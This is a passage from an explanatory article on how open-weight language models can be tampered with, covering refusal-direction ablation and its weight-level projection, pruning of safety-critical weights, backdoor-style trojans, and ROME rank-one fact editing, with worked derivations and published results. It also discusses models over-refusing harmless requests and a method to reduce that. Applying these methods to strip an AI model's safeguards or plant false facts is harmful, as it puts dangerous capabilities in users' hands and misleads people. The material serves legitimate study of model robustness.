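# Compact features and the cost of tampering with open-weight models

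## How a released model stores behaviour, and what makes an edit cheap

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help writing malware. This training only changes the weights, so anyone who downloads them can try to undo it. Tampering means changing a released model's weights or internal activations so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend.

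Some tampering takes a lot of work, but some takes very little, because certain behaviours, such as refusal, depend on a small part of what the model computes. Small edits can also rewrite a single fact or plant a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Developers might make tampering more difficult by spreading a behaviour over several parts of the model, hiding it or hardening it. Judging whether that works requires some understanding of what an edit changes.

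### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces one new token at a time. Its weights are the parameters learned during training, which are stored in large matrices and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes afresh for each input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token on its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of how the layers fit together that much later work adopts. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer "reads" from it, meaning that it multiplies the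 vector by some of its weights, and "writes" to it, meaning that it adds its result back on. In one line, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The line is schematic and leaves out a real transformer's rescaling steps. Elhage and colleagues developed their analysis on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs. But real transformers also add each layer's output to the stream, where it stays until a later layer cancels it, so a change at one layer can affect every layer after it.

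The stream has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A direction is therefore a more natural candidate for representing a concept than any single number. A direction is a fixed mixture of all the numbers, written as a vector of length one.

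### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent concepts as directions. An early hint came from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as would be expected if a single direction represented gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false, since GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs two dimensions. Many cases support the weak version, including refusal in two older models, but it is so loose that hardly anything could refute it.

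How well a linear probe detects a concept also depends on how the concept is defined. Researchers used these probes, which are simple detectors that check for a feature along a direction, to try to read the state of the board from a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white discs were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for the current player's discs against the opponent's were right 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, place in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. An attacker who has found a useful direction in one model therefore has no guarantee of finding one in the next, though one may well exist.

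A direction that lets a researcher detect a concept may not let them control it, and only control is useful for tampering. In the best-known demonstration of control, Anthropic researchers increased the activation of a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge.

Papers disagree somewhat about how well a direction keeps its meaning from layer to layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the layers of a model with a 768-dimensional stream share one working subspace and leave about 580 dimensions free, so a direction written into the free part passes through every layer unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that in practice directions can drift across layers. Both may be right, since the first result concerns unused space in one small model and the second concerns concepts that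 models learn for themselves.

### Taking one direction out

Suppose the stream held only three numbers, and for some token they were x = (2, 1, 3). Let a concept lie along d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. The dot product gives how far x extends along d: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2. Removing the concept means subtracting that much of d:

x − 2d = (2, 1, 3) − (1.2, 1.6, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 3)

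The dot product of the result with d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so a later layer that reads along d now gets zero. This operation is a projection, and it would give that layer zero for any other starting x.

The edit leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. A concept along the third coordinate would keep its value of 3, but one along the second would unintentionally change from 1 to −0.6, because that coordinate overlaps with d.

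Overlap of this sort seems to be normal in language models, which hold many features in overlapping subspaces, an arrangement known as superposition. The attacker also has to estimate d from examples with and without the concept, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that the estimate can pick up other things that happened to vary with the concept. So although the subtraction is exact, it may remove more or less than the concept. Still, removing one direction takes away a third of a three-dimensional space but very little of a 4,096-dimensional one, which is part of why a model can lose a direction and otherwise work much as before.

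### The rank of an edit

An attacker who wants the change to last puts it into the weights. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-one edit adds to it the product of a column vector u and a row vector v, so the entry in row i and column j changes by the i-th number in u times the j-th number in v. The two vectors specify the whole edit with 8,192 numbers, though it can change every entry in the matrix. The entries can't change independently, because each added row is a multiple of v. For example, if u = (1, 2, 0) and v = (4, 5, 6), the added rows are (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (0, 0, 0).

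For an input x, the edited matrix gives its old output plus u times the dot product of v and x. So v determines which inputs trigger the change, and u determines what the change adds. Projection, which deletes a direction from all of a matrix's outputs, is also a rank-one edit of that matrix.

A rank-16 edit is a sum of sixteen such products and takes 131,072 numbers, still under 1% of the matrix. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with limited compute, trains such a low-rank change and leaves the original matrix unchanged.

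An edit with a short description can still be hard to make, because someone has to find the numbers that describe it. Blind search over 8,192 numbers would be hopeless. The edit is easy when a simple calculation on the model's own activations finds good values, as it does for the refusal direction, whose removal makes a model stop refusing requests.

### Four senses of "compact"

A compact feature is a behaviour or concept that depends on only a small part of the model, but "small part" can mean several things:

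- few directions: the behaviour follows how far activations extend along one direction, or a handful;
- few parameters: it depends on a small share of the weights;
- few layers: the computation that matters happens within a narrow band of depth;
- few output tokens: the first words of the reply settle the rest.

A behaviour can be compact in one of these senses and spread out in another. If dozens of layers each add a little along the same direction, the behaviour has one direction but depends on many layers and millions of weights. A behaviour confined to one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) sits in a single layer but may still use many directions, because a head often works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions. A refusal that depends on its opening apology is compact in output tokens, but choosing that apology may involve a small or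 large part of the network.

Interpretability researchers often look for circuits, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as sparse parts of a network's graph of components that are responsible for a given behaviour. Finding a circuit shows that the behaviour depends on few components, but not that it depends on few directions.

If ten layers all write refusal along one direction, an attacker can disable all ten at once by projecting out that direction wherever it appears, so the redundancy does not defend against this attack.

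### Prompts, edits and fine-tuning

Prompting changes only the input, not the weights. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse, works on closed models too. Fine-tuning is further training in which the attacker supplies examples of the wanted behaviour and an optimiser adjusts the weights step by step until the model reproduces it. Editing skips most or all of this training and applies a calculated change directly. Some edits change the activations while the model runs, so the attacker has to apply them on every run. Edits to the weights are saved in the model file, so every copy includes them.

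*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, defines tampering as modifying a model's weights or latent representations. This includes editing and fine-tuning but not prompting. The definition also covers accidental tampering, such as when a developer fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its safeguards without noticing.

### Why a released model cannot be recalled

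The developer of a closed model can respond to problems after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found the updated model excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because the copies were on other people's machines. A "patch" for an open-weight model is a second model, which users can ignore. Input and output filters also do little against a determined user, who can run the model without them. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a developer can still stop further downloads, which slows the spread, and offer a safer replacement in the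 hope that users switch to it.

Tampered versions are just as hard to withdraw. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, mostly into compressed formats that run on consumer hardware. One repackager's account has disappeared from the site, but copies of its 936 models remain elsewhere.

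*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reported that the platform hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". These tags signal that someone has removed a model's safeguards, but they don't prove it. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models of this kind and 8,164 compressed copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026, but it used a language model to classify them and did not check the results against human judgements. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), used another method and found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000. The totals are not comparable and include an unknown number of duplicates, but each is in the thousands.

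For popular models, someone has usually removed refusal already. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covered ten base models, and nine of them already had public versions with refusal removed.

### What an attacker spends

The tampering cost of a model is the minimum resources an attacker needs to reach a stated level of harm while keeping a stated level of capability. There are five kinds of resources, and a defence may increase the amount needed of one without changing the others.

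Data means the examples an attacker trains on or uses to estimate a direction. Computation means machine time. Estimating a direction only requires running the model on some prompts, while fine-tuning also requires computing how to adjust the weights, which takes more memory and usually more time. An attacker may need little of either data or computation. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute wrote that dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes were enough to undo the fine-tuning methods then meant to resist tampering.

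Search is the effort spent on failed attempts. A first try with arbitrary settings can make a model look more resistant to tampering than it is, so Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack and kept the most harmful result that met their conditions. A published attack that takes minutes to run may have taken many earlier runs to find settings that work.

Removing a model's safeguards now takes much less skill. According to 10a Labs, it required a working knowledge of a transformer's internals before November 2025. Then an automated tool reduced the job to a single command. The number of new original altered models rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Most users need even less skill, since they can download a model that somebody else has altered.

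Finally, an edit that removes refusal is of little use to an attacker if it also wrecks the model's reasoning. Hossain and colleagues counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by at most a tenth. When they dropped that limit, some models scored as highly harmful but may have been too damaged to give practical help. With the limit in place, at least one attack still succeeded on each of the 21 open-weight models in their main comparison, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1.

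## Refusal that depends on one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that they could switch off a chat model's refusals by deleting a single direction from its residual stream, and switch them on by adding the same direction. They tested 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Those models are old now, and later researchers have disputed how many directions refusal involves, but much of the work on removing or protecting refusal still starts from this result.

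### Estimating the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This estimate is called the difference in means. Suppose the stream held three numbers, with an average of (4, 5, 3) on harmful instructions and (1, 1, 3) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction d used in the previous section's worked example. The length is also useful because it is the distance between the two averages, so adding the full vector (3, 4, 0) to a typical activation for harmless instructions turns it into a typical one for harmful instructions.

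The calculation requires no harmful answers. It gives a different vector at each layer and token position, so the researchers compared these candidates on held-out prompts. They kept the vector whose removal best stopped refusal, provided that adding it caused refusal and removing it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. They also tried to exclude candidates that might work only by blocking the words that open a refusal, such as "I cannot".

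The two sets differ in harmfulness as well as in whether the model refuses, so the estimate can mix harmfulness with refusal. The researchers therefore use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allow that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

### Two causal tests

A direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts might only be a by-product of refusal. To test whether it causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues tried both removing it from the model's activations and adding it to them.

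The researchers first removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token, so that the models could never represent it, and gave them 100 harmful instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of these, but without the direction, refusals dropped sharply and the models wrote unsafe answers. The researchers then added the direction at a single layer while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse these. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The direction is therefore necessary for most refusals and sufficient to produce one.

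Counting refusals is harder than it sounds. The researchers searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and separately had a classifier judge whether each answer was harmful. The two measures can disagree. One edited model, asked for proof that the Earth is flat, used no refusal phrase but explained that the Earth is round. Another opened with a refusal phrase and then gave harmful advice.

On a benchmark of 159 other harmful requests, the attack success rate depended heavily on the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message:

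| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and the edited models still resisted most requests when it was in place. The same prompt made no significant difference to the edited Qwen models, so its wording alone doesn't explain the result. Llama 2 may respond more strongly to system prompts. But someone who holds the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the last column is the better guide to what tampering achieves.

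Some jailbreak prompts seem to work by suppressing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied a single adversarial suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The suffix, a string of text found by an optimiser, defeats refusal when added to a harmful request. It reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length did not. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) later found that all six kinds of jailbreak they tried reduced the direction's activation, by up to 83%.

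### The same projection in the weights

An attacker can get exactly the same effect with a permanent change to the weights. Let x be the stream just before a matrix W adds its output, and let t be the input to W, so that the stream afterwards is x + Wt. Write dᵀx for the dot product of d and x. Projecting d out of the new stream gives

(x + Wt) − d dᵀ(x + Wt) = (x − d dᵀx) + (W − d dᵀW)t

= x + W′t, where W′ = W − d dᵀW

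The second line follows because dᵀx is zero: x has no component along d, provided that every earlier contribution to the stream was edited the same way. The edit therefore has to cover every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns each token into its starting vector. Each matrix changes by a rank-one term, the product of the column d and the row dᵀW. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5.

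The algebra assumes that W's output enters the stream directly. Some architectures rescale it first, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* points out that this can restore part of the removed direction.

### What else the edit changes

An attacker wants a model that still works after the edit. For the largest model in each of the five families, the edit changed scores on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics) by at most 1.5 points, and some scores rose. Across all 13 models, nearly every change on these tests was within the margin of error.

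TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, was an exception. Scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the five largest models. Arditi and colleagues suggest this is because its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation resemble requests that models refuse. The estimated direction may also have represented more than refusal, and later work supports this.

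In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimiser to adjust a random direction so that removing it stopped refusal and adding it caused refusal, with as little effect as possible on responses to harmless prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. On average across seven models, removing the optimised direction lowered the score by 40% less and stopped refusal about as well.

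### One direction or several?

If two different directions both control refusal, the title of the 2024 paper can't be quite right. Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for sets of perpendicular directions such that any mixture of them, in positive amounts, would also control refusal. These mixtures form a cone. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The larger cones were less reliable because more of the directions sampled from them worked poorly, especially in small models.

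A cone can still come from a single mechanism. Two directions at right angles can each overlap with a third, so removing either one weakens the third. Even without that overlap, later layers may compute one direction partly from another. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with two refusal directions at right angles. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore set a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either leaves the other's expression unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions passed, though each new one was generally weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, which exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction once four were removed. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce this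 gain. This is decent evidence for more than one mechanism. However, the optimiser used the same target answers each time, and these came from models edited with the original single direction, which may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and requests that treat the model as human. The directions were clearly different. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for some pairs.

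Yet adding almost any of the directions had much the same effect. The researchers chose test prompts so that the unedited models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Adding a direction usually raised both refusal rates to 85% or more. The direction for incomplete requests was the main exception, with a weaker effect in Llama 3 8B and almost none in Qwen 7B. At these strengths a model refuses nearly everything, so refusal rates can differ little between directions. The style of the refusals did vary. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, and another made it cite safety or the law.

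To see what the directions had in common, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found a core set of refusal features that recurred across the categories, and many others that were specific to one style or subject. The 11 directions appeared to be different mixtures of largely the same features.

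The results for removal are less consistent. On a common pool of harmful prompts, removing the direction for one category undid at most 14% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B and at most 39% in Llama 3 8B, but between 1% and 74% in Qwen 7B. Joad and colleagues also report that refusals of unsafe requests collapsed when they removed a safety direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% that removing their core safety direction undid in Gemma. The results are clearer for a single direction averaged over all 11 categories. Although the individual directions were diverse, removing this average undid 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen.

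Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, measured how many directions it takes to control refusal in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and adding more gave little or no improvement. Different estimation methods found different directions that worked about equally well. But when a system prompt told the model to refuse every request, removing even five directions didn't reliably stop the refusals. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's answers became incoherent. Perhaps refusal on instruction relies on more general abilities, which an attacker can't remove without damaging the model.

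Refusals for lack of knowledge also have their own direction. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding either the knowledge direction or the safety direction generally made models refuse more, with a strong effect in Llama and a weaker one in Gemma. In the paper's example, the refusal cited a lack of knowledge with the knowledge direction and safety concerns with the safety direction.

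The dispute is partly about what "one direction" means. In the models tested, one direction is enough to control safety refusals, but other directions also work. The evidence for several directions comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so it provides little information about the largest ones.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model has to recognise that a request is harmful and then decline it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that these steps have separate directions. Chat software wraps each message in a template, which adds a few tokens between the user's last word and the reply. At the end of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model then gave the wrong response. At the end of the template, they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

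Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish them. They followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". They found that adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They concluded that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

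That conclusion is a little too strong. In the discussion of a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, whereas refusing would mean declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. If so, it would push the model towards "No" however the model judged the request, so the test can't show that the judgement stayed the same. It does show that the two directions have different effects.

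Fine-tuning provides better evidence that a model can still recognize harmful requests when it no longer refuses them. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. They used this signal to build a detector, which on Qwen2 identified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety classifier. As with other filters, a user can leave the detector out. *HARC* (2026) extracts the harmfulness and refusal directions to couple them, but this is meant to protect against jailbreak prompts, not edits to the weights.

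### How several directions can fail together

A model with several refusal directions can survive the loss of one if each direction can produce a refusal without the others. But researchers usually look for directions whose removal makes the model comply, and refusal depends on any direction that fully meets this test. If they found five such directions, removing any one of them would be enough to make the model comply.

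As a toy example, suppose that a model refuses if the sum of three signals reaches 8. On a harmful request the signals are 4, 3 and 3, so the total is 10 and the model refuses. Removing any one signal lowers the total to 6 or 7, and the model complies. On a harmless request all three signals are near zero, but increasing any one of them enough makes the model refuse. Each signal therefore passes both causal tests, although refusal depends on all three.

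Now lower the threshold to 3. Each signal is enough by itself, so an attacker has to remove all three. This is functional redundancy, meaning that several pathways each suffice for a behaviour. The signals are the same in both cases, and only the way the model combines them has changed. (The lower threshold also has a cost, since a faint signal from a harmless request is now more likely to trigger a refusal.)

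Nobody has shown that real models add up signals like this, but the first version fits much of the evidence. It would explain why adding any of Joad and colleagues' directions has much the same effect. Real models may also be more fragile than the toy, because removing one direction can weaken others in later layers. But refusal in Gemma 2 2B partly survived the loss of individual independent directions, since removing more of them kept raising the attack success rate.

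Removing the difference-in-means direction seems to bypass any partial redundancy in refusal. Coalson and Hong removed this direction from four models and tested them on 200 harmful prompts, and the attack success rate rose sharply in all four. They describe refusal in current models as "fail-open", like a door that unlocks when its power fails, because losing one part leaves the model complying.

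### How much of the network safety needs

An attacker can also look for the individual weights that matter for safety. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues scored every weight in two Llama 2 chat models separately for its contribution to refusing harmful requests and to ordinary tasks. They then zeroed the weights that mattered for safety but not for ordinary tasks. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing less than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate to close to 100%.

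Each matrix is made up of rank-one pieces, called ranks. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, was also enough to break the model's safety. One such edit raised the attack success rate to 71% on plain harmful requests and above 90% under two stronger attacks, while average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed at 0.58.

The weights most important for safety were often important for other abilities too. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores without trying to spare useful ones, accuracy on six tasks fell to about 0.35, no better than random guessing, which would score about 0.38. Their better edits at the 3% level kept accuracy above 0.5, which they regard as a mild loss. But a drop to 0.5 would erase about two fifths of the model's margin over guessing.

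The 3% figure is a share of the model's parameters. In a model with 7 billion parameters, that is about 200 million numbers, whereas a refusal direction takes only a few thousand. Wei and colleagues' figures come only from Llama 2, and newer models may spread safety more widely.

If safety depends on so few weights, an obvious defence is to freeze them during training. Wei and colleagues tested this against fine-tuning on harmless examples, which can weaken refusal by accident. With ten examples, the attack success rate was 53% without protection and 23% when about two thirds of the weights, chosen for their importance to safety, were frozen. With 100 examples, the same protection lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. Freezing the weights behind a behaviour can therefore fail to protect it, even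 when the behaviour is compact enough to remove easily.

### Removing a direction to repair over-refusal

Many models also refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "how do I kill a Python process?". A similar edit can reduce this over-refusal. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) estimated a false-refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on ordinary requests from the average on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

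After the false-refusal direction was removed without adjustment, Llama 2 7B answered every request in a difficult set of harmless ones, up from 15%, but it also answered 46% of harmful requests, up from 2%. The false-refusal direction overlapped with the true refusal direction, so removing it also removed part of the true refusal direction.

The researchers therefore subtracted the overlap before making the edit. If v is the true refusal direction, with length one, and w is the false-refusal vector, the corrected vector is

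w′ = w − λ(v·w)v

With λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to v. For example, if v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the overlap v·w is 0.6 and w′ is (0, 0.8). Removing the corrected vector raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with the difficult harmless requests from 15% to 66%, while compliance with harmful ones rose only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

Compliance with the same kind of harmless request also rose in the four other models tested, for example from 5% to 31% in Llama 2 70B. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by about one point at most. The gains were smaller on a different set of harmless requests, where compliance fell by a point in two models. Compliance with harmful requests sometimes rose too, for example from 3.1% to 6.1% in Llama 3 8B on one set. Some effect of this kind is unsurprising, because directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers.

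A developer can also choose a value of λ between 0 and 1. With full separation (λ = 1), a model may stay too cautious about ambiguous requests, such as how to cut the head off a fish. A lower λ makes it more willing to answer these, but leaves more of the true refusal direction in the vector being removed. With no correction (λ = 0), the model let through 46% of harmful requests.

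## Changing one fact with a rank-one edit

Refusal affects a model's replies to a whole class of requests, but an attacker may want to change something narrower, such as a single fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by making a rank-one edit to one weight matrix. In one example, the edited model places the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Meng, Bau and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge, but warned that people could also use it to insert misinformation. Others have since adapted the idea to plant trojans.

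### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues first looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
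- In the restoration run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored activation carried information that matters for the answer.

The researchers traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the stream at one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. Activations just before the answer also had a strong effect, as expected. The effect at the subject's name was a new finding, and MLPs contributed more to it than attention did (6.6 points against 1.6).

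Causal tracing locates a fact only approximately. Restoring a single MLP's output had almost no effect, so the MLP figures come from restoring the outputs of about ten neighbouring layers together. The location can also depend on wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's city at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three phrasings was used.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

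An MLP, also called a feed-forward layer, has two main matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the stream at a token into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into Wk, which the layer adds to the stream. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject, and Wk as a value that holds the information the layer retrieves about that subject. In their account, middle layers look up the subject's properties, and attention in later layers copies these to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact.

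To rewrite a fact, the editor needs a key and a new value. The key is the subject's average k across several contexts. To find the value, an optimiser searches for an output vector that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. This search doesn't change the weights. The rank-one edit then changes W so that it returns the new value for that key.

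### Deriving the update

Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already uses, and the columns of V their values. The editor wants a new matrix W′ that returns v for the key k and otherwise disturbs the old pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

Meng and colleagues assume that the original W was already the best least-squares fit to the old pairs, which means that

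WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The constraint brings in a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves

(W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint W′k = v gives

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The change is a column times a row, so it has rank one. The column Λ points from the value the layer returns now to the value the editor wants. In the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, the factor C⁻¹ makes the edit smaller along directions that other keys use heavily. Because the formula no longer contains V, the editor needs only an estimate of C from ordinary text, not a list of the facts to protect.

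Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The Space Needle has the key k₁ = (1, 0) and another landmark has k₂ = (1, 1). The editor wants the edited matrix to return (0, 2) for k₁ and still return (1, 1) for k₂.

C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). So C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −1). The dot product of this row with k₁ is 1, and with k₂ it is 0, so the edit affects k₁ and leaves k₂ alone. The column is Λ = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). Their product has rows (−1, 1) and (2, −2), and adding it to W gives W′ with rows (0, 1) and (2, −1). Then

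W′k₁ = (0, 2) and W′k₂ = (1, 1)

A cruder edit that used k₁ itself as the row would also give k₁ its new value, but it would change the other landmark's value from (1, 1) to (0, 3).

Two dimensions allow only two independent keys. After the edit, a third key, (0, 1), would return (1, −1) instead of (0, 1). If C had included this key, the edit would have split the error between it and k₂. When a real layer has more keys than dimensions, the formula can only keep the total disturbance small.

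### The CounterFact tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of 21,919 false statements that models initially find unlikely. Each statement comes with about two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. If an edit makes the model place the Space Needle in Paris, for instance, the neighbours are other things in Seattle, and the model should still place them in Seattle.

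The first two scores below are the percentages of prompts on which the model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one. The third is the percentage of neighbour prompts on which it still assigns the higher probability to the true answer.

| Model and method | New fact | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
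| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact also changed many of the neighbours, while ROME left most of them unchanged. Limiting how much fine-tuning could change the weights also protected the neighbours, but the new fact then carried over to fewer than half of the paraphrases.

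These scores only compare two answers, and a model can score the new one higher without being likely to write it, so the researchers also looked at free text. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still wrote that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy and astrophysics, as it had before the edit. ROME changes a fact in only one direction. After an edit that changes the Space Needle's location, the model may still name it when asked for a landmark in Seattle, and changing that takes a second edit.

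### Side effects and many edits

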